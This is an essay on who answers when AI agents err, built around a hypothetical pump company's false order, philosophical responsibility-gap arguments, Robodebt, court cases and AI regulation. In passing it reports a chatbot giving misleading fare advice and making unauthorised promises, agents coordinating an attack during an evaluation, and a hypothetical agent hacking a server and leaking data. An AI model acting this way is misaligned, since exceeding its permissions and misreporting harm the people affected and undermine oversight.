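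AI increases the number of people and organizations that contribute to an outcome, which can make it harder to tell who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car, whose behavior may depend on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They also point out that large bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machine learning.

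Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is wrongly blamed for an automated system's failure that they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators.

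All of these could happen at the pump company, and they need different remedies. If a dozen people each made a small choice about the order form, better records would show who decided what. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, "If you can't reconstruct the chain, you can't defend the workflow." But perfect records would not close a true responsibility gap, since they would show only that nobody was at fault. Firing a clerk who had 10.8 seconds to approve each message would give the company somebody to blame without explaining why the order went through.

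A responsibility gap can also lead to a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing John Danaher, note that people who want someone to blame may look for a scapegoat if they can't find a proper target.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from a division of responsibility that works well for ordinary machines. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.

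Machines that learn while they operate do not fit this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the delay. The elevator learns by trial and error, so its makers have to allow some errors. Matthias thinks the programmer gradually turns from a coder, who can check every line, into the creator of something she can't fully inspect.

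Applied to the pumps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody had enough control over what the agents did with the customer's email.
3. Nobody could foresee what they would do.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the parts order.

The conclusion follows from the first premise and either the second or the third, so a critic who accepts the first has to reject both of the others.

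Unlike Matthias's machines, the language model inside a company's agent usually stays fixed while it is in use. But the agent's behavior also depends on its memory, its instructions and the messages it receives from other agents, and no engineer can tell from the model how the agent will treat a particular "if." Matthias's concern about the loss of predictability therefore applies reasonably well to these agents.

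His assumption about supervision fits the pump company less well. One of his examples is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the machine's purpose. The pump company had people who could read an email and phone the customer, but it chose to take them out of the relay.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts replies to this kind of argument into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that such gaps exist, some accept them without much concern, and some think they are a real problem.

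### Could anyone foresee it?

An executive who knows the sales agent's error rate can be almost certain that it will cause a false order within a month, even though nobody could have predicted that it would misread this particular email. Suppose that the agent misreads one order message in 1,000, and that the company receives 200 a day, or 4,000 a month. The chance of at least one false order in a month is then 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 98 percent.

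Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it, saying that a statistic about how well elevators perform does not guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. He seems right about the single misread email, since a general error rate does not enable anyone to prevent that one mistake. But the executive decided whether anyone would check the agent's records at all, and the error rate was the information she needed for that decision. Similarly, a restaurant that stops checking the temperature of its refrigerators can't predict which customer will get sick, but few people would accept that as an excuse.

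Responsibility depends heavily on how specific the foresight has to be. The general knowledge that AI makes mistakes is too vague, because it would make everyone who uses an agent blameworthy for anything it does. The finding that agents tend to lose conditions when they summarize is specific enough to act on, and by 2026 anyone designing such a workflow could have read it in published experiments. A designer who built the same workflow three years earlier would have had a better excuse.

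A responsibility gap is most plausible the first time a new kind of failure occurs. When OpenAI's agents organized an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the people running the evaluation could at least argue that they had not expected such coordination. Anyone who runs a similar swarm now can't make that argument.

### Did anyone have control?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that superiors, because they are in command, can be morally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. He rejects the usual argument that nobody is responsible because no commander controls what the weapon does. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes Sven Nyholm's similar view that people can be responsible for what machines do under their supervision, as they can for other people they supervise, even without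 controlling the immediate cause of each action.

The comparison with management fits the pump company well. A factory manager decides who may use the test bench and when production stops, even though she doesn't do the manual work herself. The executive didn't choose the words "firm order," but she could have kept the company from buying four months' worth of parts based on those words alone.

A human clerk who recorded the order carelessly would share the blame with her manager, but an agent can't bear the clerk's share. If nobody else did anything wrong, no one bears it. This is probably the most defensible version of the claim that responsibility can go missing.

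Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, would not call even this a gap. As Danaher summarizes the argument, nothing is missing if responsibility can be traced to people. If it can't, and the machine is not the kind of thing one can blame, then nobody deserves blame, and it is a mistake to demand that someone bear it.

This is persuasive for blame, since nobody complains of a responsibility gap when lightning destroys a warehouse. It is much weaker in the case of a regular customer whose pumps arrived two months late because the company had reserved its capacity for the false order. She may not care whether anyone is blameworthy, but she wants an explanation and perhaps some money. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission that treats having nobody to give an explanation, nobody to blame and nobody to pay compensation as three separate gaps, so an argument against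 one leaves the others open.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can also take on responsibility before anything happens. Matthias relies on this himself when he says an operator accepts responsibility by putting a machine into use. He thinks she can accept it only because the manual tells her what to expect. But a person can knowingly accept responsibility for something unpredictable, as dog owners and ship captains do.

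Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, develops a version that does not require fault. He argues that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a truck driver who runs over a child despite driving with all due care. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened, say what precautions he took and acknowledge his part in it.

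The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and this accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument for his own view, but offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family.

If Kiener is right, the executive who approved the workflow has to answer to the customers whose pumps were late, even if she took every reasonable precaution. The customer who wrote the email does not, because he had no duty to protect the pump company's schedule. This doesn't affect the argument about blame, but it means that someone can be accountable even when nobody is to blame.

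A company can name an owner for each workflow before the agents start. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. The article adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend the workflow. If the company names a junior planner who can't stop a purchase, it has only decided in advance who will take the blame. A simple test is whether the owner can pause the agents without asking anyone.

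### Shared responsibility does not have to add up to 100 percent

If the false order costs $300,000, several parties can split the bill, and whatever one pays reduces what the others owe. One party's blame doesn't reduce the others' in this way. Suppose the designer and the executive each knew about the problem, and either could have stopped the order alone. The other's failure doesn't let either of them claim to be only half responsible, because each could have prevented the whole loss.

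Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. For a self-driving vehicle, he lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part. The hard question is then how to deal with so many answerable people.

This is a difficulty because when twelve people share a duty, it can easily happen that nobody performs it. A customer whose pumps are late is hardly better off with twelve partial explanations than with none. Having many responsible people is an answer to the gap argument, but it makes the problem of many hands worse.

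Thompson's own approach was to judge officials as individuals, by asking what each person did and whether she had a valid excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. This avoids blaming the whole organization, or automatically blaming whoever is at the top. The approach works just as well in a company.

### What four people at the pump company knew

Suppose an investigation finds the following:

| | What they knew | What they could change |
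|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | The customer was bidding for a tender. She did not know that the agent had recorded an order. | She could have corrected the record if she had seen it, but not the workflow. |
| Workflow designer | The order form had no option for a conditional order. She did not know this customer. | She could have added the option or required a signed purchase order. |
| Executive who removed the check | A clerk used to catch about one misread order a month. | She could have kept the clerk, or kept a check on large orders only. |
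| Vendor | Its model sometimes drops conditions. It did not know how the company used the records. | It could have warned its customers, but it could not see or stop this order. |

On these facts, the executive seems most to blame. She knew what kind of error the clerk was catching, had the power to keep the check, and removed it anyway. The designer also deserves some blame, but if she asked for a "conditional" option and somebody refused to pay for it, most of her share would go to that person.

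The sales manager had the most useful knowledge, since she knew about the tender, but she had no occasion to use it. She would still be easy to blame, because the false order carries her department's name. She would bear more responsibility if she had received a weekly list of large orders and had time to read it, but didn't. The vendor's responsibility depends mostly on what it told its buyers. If it had promised that the agent never misreads an order, it would deserve much more of the blame.

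Small changes to the facts could also clear everyone of blame. Suppose the designer had tested the agent on hundreds of conditional orders and it had handled them all correctly. Suppose too that the executive had kept the clerk for six months and the clerk had found nothing to correct. Then perhaps nobody would be to blame for the 4,000 pumps. The executive would still be accountable, because she approved the workflow and the company needs somebody to explain the loss and prevent the next one.

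### Gaps worth tolerating

Some philosophers think that society should live with cases like that. Simpson and Müller (2016), as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. We accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept autonomous machines on similar terms, if the technology reduces overall risk, minimizes the risk to each person involved, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

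Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, but reply that appealing to "reasonable precautions" assumes agreement on what those are. The term has a fairly clear meaning for bridges, because engineers have built them for a very long time, but people still disagree about what reasonable care requires for AI.

Suppose the clerk costs the pump company $60,000 a year, and a false order of this size costs $400,000. If removing her raises the yearly chance of such an order by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, and removing her looks reasonable. If the increase is 25 points, the expected loss is $100,000, and removing her looks careless. The executive can't call the loss bad luck unless she tried to find out which estimate of the increase was closer. Both estimates of the loss leave out the harm to suppliers and regular customers, who never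 agreed to take the risk.

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option violates a real obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients wrongs somebody whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine make some of these choices could relieve people of that burden, but only if they accept that nobody will be responsible in the usual way. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile.

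The pump company might face such a choice after a flood, if two towns needed its last emergency pumps. Even then, an agent probably wouldn't relieve people of much of the burden, because somebody would have to write or approve the rule it followed, and the town that got nothing would want to hear from that person. The false order is a much easier case, because nobody faced a conflict between obligations and a phone call would have settled the matter.

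### Who managers say should answer

Most companies have not decided who is responsible when an agent makes a serious error. In Wharton's October 2026 survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, reported by Entrepreneur, about a quarter chose the employee using the agent, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the risk team. Around 10 percent chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

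If opinions within a single company were divided the same way, two randomly chosen managers would name the same party about one time in five (3 × 0.25² + 0.1² = 0.20). The survey can't confirm this because its respondents came from many companies, and colleagues may agree more than strangers do.

Some of the disagreement may also be reasonable, because the question did not specify a case and the right answer depends on the case. At the retailer that sent 18,000 false notices, the employee who wrote the faulty instructions is an obvious candidate. The sales manager at the pump company is a less obvious one, since he or she merely works near the agent. It is more worrying that many leaders have no answer prepared. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the Wharton study, said that when he put the question to senior leaders, they most often replied that they had never thought about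 it.

Employees seem no better informed. ITPro reports that in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, a third of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. This is a more basic failure than a responsibility gap. A worker who notices that an order looks wrong can't help if she doesn't know whom to tell.

IT executives seem to expect to be the crumple zone when agents fail. UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large US organizations. Three in four believed that IT leaders would be held responsible if an agent broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who expected the vendor to be held responsible. Nearly a quarter said they would be expected to resign or step aside after a serious public incident.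 Yet six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organization.

Workato, which sells software for controlling agents, paid for the survey, so it had an interest in alarming answers. The executives were also predicting blame rather than reporting blame they had received. Some IT leaders could presumably have blocked unapproved agents, or at least told the board that they couldn't.

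MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69 percent of a panel of experts, assembled by the magazine and BCG, thought that holding agents accountable requires new management approaches. The 25 percent who disagreed warned that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organizations accountable. An Australian case gives this minority some support, because its technology was very simple and the failures were mostly human.

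### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It mainly compared the earnings people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records.

Before Robodebt, a government employee would look into a mismatch and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference, sometimes from several years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find her old payslips, the system spread her annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. The number of these interventions reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

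Averaging gives the wrong income for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half a year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would spread the A$26,000 over all 26 two-week periods and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each. It would then bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

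The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal.

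The Commission found people who had known about the problem, in a case that could easily have been presented as a responsibility gap. Two departments, several ministers and many officials took part over more than four years, and a computer produced the debts. But lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors in writing in 2017 that people were receiving false debts. From that year, tribunal members repeatedly found that averaging alone did not prove a debt.

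The Commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. His department had first told him that the plan needed new legislation and then stopped saying so, and he had not asked why. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It referred several people to other bodies for possible action, in a chapter that the government did not publish at the time.

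The penalties were light compared with the seriousness of the findings. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. Those who had left the public service could not lose rank or pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

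Robodebt shows that people can mistake responsibility divided among many people for a responsibility gap, though it does not refute Matthias, because its formula did not learn and anyone could have checked its arithmetic. Taylor knew that the debts were false but had no power to stop them, while those with the power did not ask or did not speak up. The same division could easily arise at the pump company between a planner who thinks the order is odd and an executive who never hears about it.

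Establishing who had known what also took a public inquiry that could summon ministers and demand internal documents, and its findings came nearly four years after the government stopped relying on averaging. No such inquiry will investigate the 4,000 pumps, so the company will have to rely on whatever it recorded when it removed the clerk about who proposed the change, what errors she had been catching, and who approved it.

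## Legal liability and the duties of companies

Even if nobody at the pump company deserves blame for the false order, a court usually has several possible grounds for making the company pay:

- Contract. A seller that promised pumps by June and delivers them in August has normally broken the contract, however careful it was.
- Negligence. A company that did not take reasonable care may owe compensation to the people it harmed.
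- Vicarious liability. An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.
- Strict liability. A manufacturer can owe compensation for an injury from a defective product even if it was not careless.

If the tender goes to a rival, the parts supplier can therefore demand payment from the pump company, and regular customers can claim for late deliveries. The customer that wrote "if we win" owes nothing because it never placed an order.

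### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company might try to avoid paying by arguing that its software acted on its own. Air Canada came close to this argument in a small-claims case in British Columbia, and lost. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot answered that travelers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after the trip. It also linked to the airline's actual policy page, which ruled out applications after travel.

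Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two tickets at full price and applied for a refund within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," but the airline still refused it. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said Air Canada's argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." The phrase "a separate legal entity" was his paraphrase, though The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attributes it to the airline. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02,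 including C$650.88 in damages.

The ruling also contains two human errors. The full fares it lists add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the discounted outbound ticket comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23. Moffatt therefore received C$20 too little.

The case is well known but has limited legal authority. A small-claims tribunal doesn't set binding precedent, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Rivers also based the award on carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defense. It would still have had to justify its own conduct instead of blaming the software.

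### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. A legal agent owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for losses. An AI agent can't consent to this relationship and has no assets to pay with.

Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law, regards an AI agent as a tool of the company that uses it. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) largely agrees and adds that software, however complex, becomes a legal person only if legislators make it one.

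Some scholars want AI agents to be legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that this would not solve the problem. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom legal authorities can find, question and replace. Making the pump company's sales agent a legal person would not give it such an officeholder.

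Courts could still borrow parts of agency law. Suppose the sales agent offers a customer 20 percent off without permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the company would have to honor the discount if its own behavior had led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to offer it. DeMott thinks the doctrine could help courts decide who pays. Mik doubts that it fits, because a customer on a website may see only one party, the company. It may also be unnecessary, since a company is already responsible for its tools.

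Deciding what the company knows is harder. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the important facts that its agent learned on the job. If a customer tells a human salesperson that a late delivery will shut down its plant, the company can't easily claim ignorance later. If the customer tells only an AI sales agent, a court that extended this rule to software might treat the company as knowing everything its agents had processed. DeMott thinks the rule could simplify litigation. Mik urges caution because nobody can readily extract the information stored in a model's parameters. The pump company's case is easier because the customer's email is still on the company's server.

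In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for AI agents but would adapt it rather than abandon it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) warns that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that make decisions very quickly and in ways nobody can interpret.

### Contracts made by software

The purchasing agent's parts order can bind the company even if the AI is not a legal agent. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, provided the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the definition of "electronic agent" is broad enough to cover modern AI agents, though courts can still decide when attribution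 is appropriate.

Two programs can also make a contract with each other. Under the Ohio statute reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, they can do this even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The pump company therefore can't cancel its parts order just because everyone was asleep when its purchasing agent placed it.

Arguing that nobody expected the order also wouldn't help much. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws that the UN General Assembly endorsed in December 2024, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone is not enough to deny attribution. The template has legal force only in countries that enact it, and it leaves in place other rules on the consequences of the action.

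One of those rules, found in many legal systems, lets a company escape a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this rule to software in Quoine v. B2C2 in 2020. After a technical fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed them. Because a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the majority considered its programmer's knowledge instead and found that the programmer had not known of any mistake. Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades.

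Those programs followed fixed rules, so the case is less helpful for a language model whose designer can't predict what it will offer. The case also does little to help the pump company, because a parts supplier that receives an unusually large but complete order may welcome it without suspecting a mistake.

The company could make its position worse after discovering the error, because agency law lets a principal ratify, or approve afterward, a deal it never authorized. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* lists ratification among the ways agents' contracts could bind companies. If a manager learns of the false order and still accepts the parts, a court might treat that as approval.

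Money that has already left the account may be harder to recover. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under US commercial law, a business and its bank can agree on a reasonable security procedure for payments. If the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally bears the loss even if the payment was unauthorized.

### Amazon v. Perplexity and the Hangzhou case

The most important ruling on an autonomous agent so far is about computer access. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the Amazon store, then sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law. A district court barred the agent in March 2026. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. MediaPost's *Appeals Court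 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the appeals court left its ruling in place.

The judges asked who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that the agent sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed the site with Perplexity's help. They called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," according to McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

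The ruling was preliminary, and the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts. They noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The court's reasoning suggests that if the pump company's purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's website, the pump company is the one accessing the site. The answer could differ for an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers.

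A Chinese court also refused to treat an AI system as a legal person, but in that case the user lost. In June 2025, a chatbot gave a user false information about a university campus, promised to compensate him if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue, which he did. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim in January 2026. It held that the system could not express a legally binding intent, and that its developer had not authorized it to do so on the company's behalf, Sixth Tone reports.

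Moffatt won and the Hangzhou user lost partly because Moffatt complained about careless information on the airline's own fares, while the Hangzhou user also tried to enforce a promise that the company had never authorized the chatbot to make. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, so a wrong answer alone doesn't make the provider liable, and clear warnings to users help its defense. A company that sets up an agent to take orders would find it much harder to argue that it had not authorized the agent to make commitments.

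### The directors' duty to have a reporting system

Directors have duties of their own, which Delaware law sets for many large US companies. In 1996, in a case about the healthcare company Caremark, a Delaware court described a duty to try in good faith to set up a system that reports problems to the board. The state's Supreme Court adopted the standard in Stone v. Ritter in 2006. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no real attempt to have such a system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. They must prove bad faith, which is very hard, and it is not enough to show that the system worked badly.

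In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to go ahead over a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2023, a lower court ruled in a McDonald's case that officers, not just directors, have a duty of oversight and must report serious warnings upward.

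The false order alone would probably not support such a claim, because these cases mostly concern lawbreaking and safety, not ordinary business losses. But suppose customers report cracked pump casings, and the service agent condenses the reports into "warranty claims slightly above average." If somebody is later injured, a court might have to decide whether the directors had a reporting system.

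No court appears to have decided whether directors can meet their duty of oversight with a monitoring system made of AI agents. The directors could argue that Delaware law doesn't prescribe a particular form of system, and that their agents read every complaint, which no human department did. Their case would be weaker if they had never asked how safety warnings reached them, or if they knew the agents failed to pass on warnings and did nothing about it. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. An agent is not an officer, employee or expert, but its summary might count as a company record.

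Because of the bad faith requirement, a relay that loses warnings may protect directors from the claim that they consciously ignored them, since they can't consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. Their best protection against the claim that they never had a reporting system is evidence that they tried to build a good one, such as minutes showing that they discussed safety and had someone compare the agents' summaries with the original complaints.

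### Named managers in UK finance

UK financial regulation makes it harder for senior managers to avoid liability by not knowing what happens in their firms. Banks have had to assign responsibilities to named senior managers since 2016, and most other financial firms since 2019. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize her personally if it shows that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

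In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. A computer migration in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. The case suggests that a manager who relies on someone else's system has to check how well it works, although it did not involve AI agents.

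The pump company isn't subject to these rules, but its bank is. If the bank broke a rule and the manager in charge had received only agents' summaries, the regulator would have to show that relying on them was unreasonable. No published decision seems to settle when such reliance is unreasonable. Tests of the summaries, a record of known failures and a way for staff to contact her directly would presumably help her defense.

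### Rules written for AI

Several newer rules deal with AI more directly, but they bind different parties and require different evidence:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use such systems | Overseers with competence, training and authority; logs kept for at least six months; notice to affected workers |
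| EU product liability directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Relevant evidence if a court orders it |
| California's ban on the autonomy defense | Defendants that developed, modified or used the AI | No particular records |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No legal requirement, but it recommends limits on agents and named human responsibility |

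The AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but most of the pump company's relay falls outside them. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their behavior or personal traits. An orchestrator that gave late shifts to employees with poor attendance records would probably qualify, but one that gave the next order to whoever was free probably would not. An agent that passes a sales forecast to purchasing probably would not qualify either. The EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

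Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes that the product liability directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so it would not help the company recover the cost of surplus parts. But if a defective pump injured a homeowner, the company could be liable whether an agent or an engineer had made the mistake. If the company defied a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume that the pump was defective.

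An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deletes its logs after six months may therefore lose its best evidence before anyone sues.

California's law, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault. The pump company couldn't argue that the sales agent acted on its own, but it could show that it had tested the agent on hundreds of conditional orders.

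A Singapore government agency published the country's framework in January 2026, and a working group it convened published a discussion paper on liability in May. The Business Times describes an example in which a personal assistant agent has to book a class at midnight, but the server holding its user's data is down, so the agent hacks the server and leaks other people's information. A court would normally ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not each step that led to it. It may still be difficult to decide which company should have foreseen the harm, since separate firms may have built the model, supplied its tools and hosted the system.

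### How contracts move the loss

The party that pays the injured customer may not bear the final cost. A contract between the vendor and the deployer, the company that uses the agent, can cap what the vendor owes and can include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2 says in IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* that vendors may seek such protection from their customers, and that companies should negotiate over it.

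Suppose the false order costs the pump company $300,000, and its contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $24,000. Even if the model clearly caused the loss, the vendor would pay at most 8 percent of it. If the company had also promised to indemnify the vendor, it could lose more if a customer sued the vendor directly.

Such a contract doesn't normally prevent outsiders from suing. In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants sued the maker of hiring software over alleged discrimination. In 2024, a US judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday itself had acted as an agent for employers. Workday could be treated as an agent because, unlike its software, it is a legal person. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

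### Records as evidence

To recover even the $24,000, the pump company would have to prove what went wrong, using the customer's email, the agent's instructions, the model version, the record the agent produced and the messages that followed. If the company kept only the order record, the vendor could argue that the company itself had chosen a form with no option for a conditional order.

After the Amazon ruling, HaystackID pointed out that evidence of what an agent did can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. A company that waits for a lawsuit before asking the vendor for its logs may find they no longer exist. Mondaq reports that Visa already requires companies offering payments by AI agents to verify the user's instructions and preserve transaction records.

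Air Canada lost on two issues because it did not provide evidence. It relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so that defense failed. It also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's. He drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline.

Complete records also carry a risk, because they may show that a company had a warning in its files for weeks without acting on it. But a company that deletes records once it expects a lawsuit can face penalties in many courts, and it can no longer use them to find the error.

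Even a well-documented case may end without anyone learning who should have prevented the harm. Companies often settle, and a settlement usually sets an amount without assigning fault to individuals. In Moffatt, Rivers did not need to ask who at Air Canada should have compared the chatbot's answers with the bereavement page, and the airline could pay the C$812.02 without making anyone responsible for that check.

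## Deciding which hand-offs keep a person

A company has to decide before any loss occurs which hand-offs are worth a person's time. The basic rule is to keep a person at a hand-off if

error rate × added chance of catching the error × loss averted > cost of review and delay.

The added chance is how much a reviewer raises the probability that an error comes to light in time. If 70 percent of errors come to light in time with a reviewer, and a later check would catch 20 percent in time without one, the added chance is 50 percentage points. The loss averted is the damage the reviewer can still prevent when the error comes to light.

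Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of items wrong and a reviewer adds a 50 percent chance of catching an error. If an error costs $40,000, checking an item is worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 40,000 = $200, which pays for four hours of work at $50 an hour. If an error costs $500, checking is worth up to $2.50, enough for three minutes of work.

Manufacturers have long used a similar rule for incoming parts. Baudin (2017) describes the version that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is above that number, the manufacturer inspects every part, and if it is below, none. Inspecting only a sample is never the cheapest option. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind this rule, including that any product with a defective part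 will fail a final test. The pump company has no such test for a false order, so an error that the reviewer misses may cost far more than a repair.

The all-or-none result holds only for items that are alike, so the company has to sort its hand-offs into narrow groups of similar items. In ITPro's example, an agent that handles invoices could settle small differences itself and send unusual cases to a person, while a change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check outside the agent's control. A single setting for all invoices would be wrong for at least one of these.

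### What the rule leaves out

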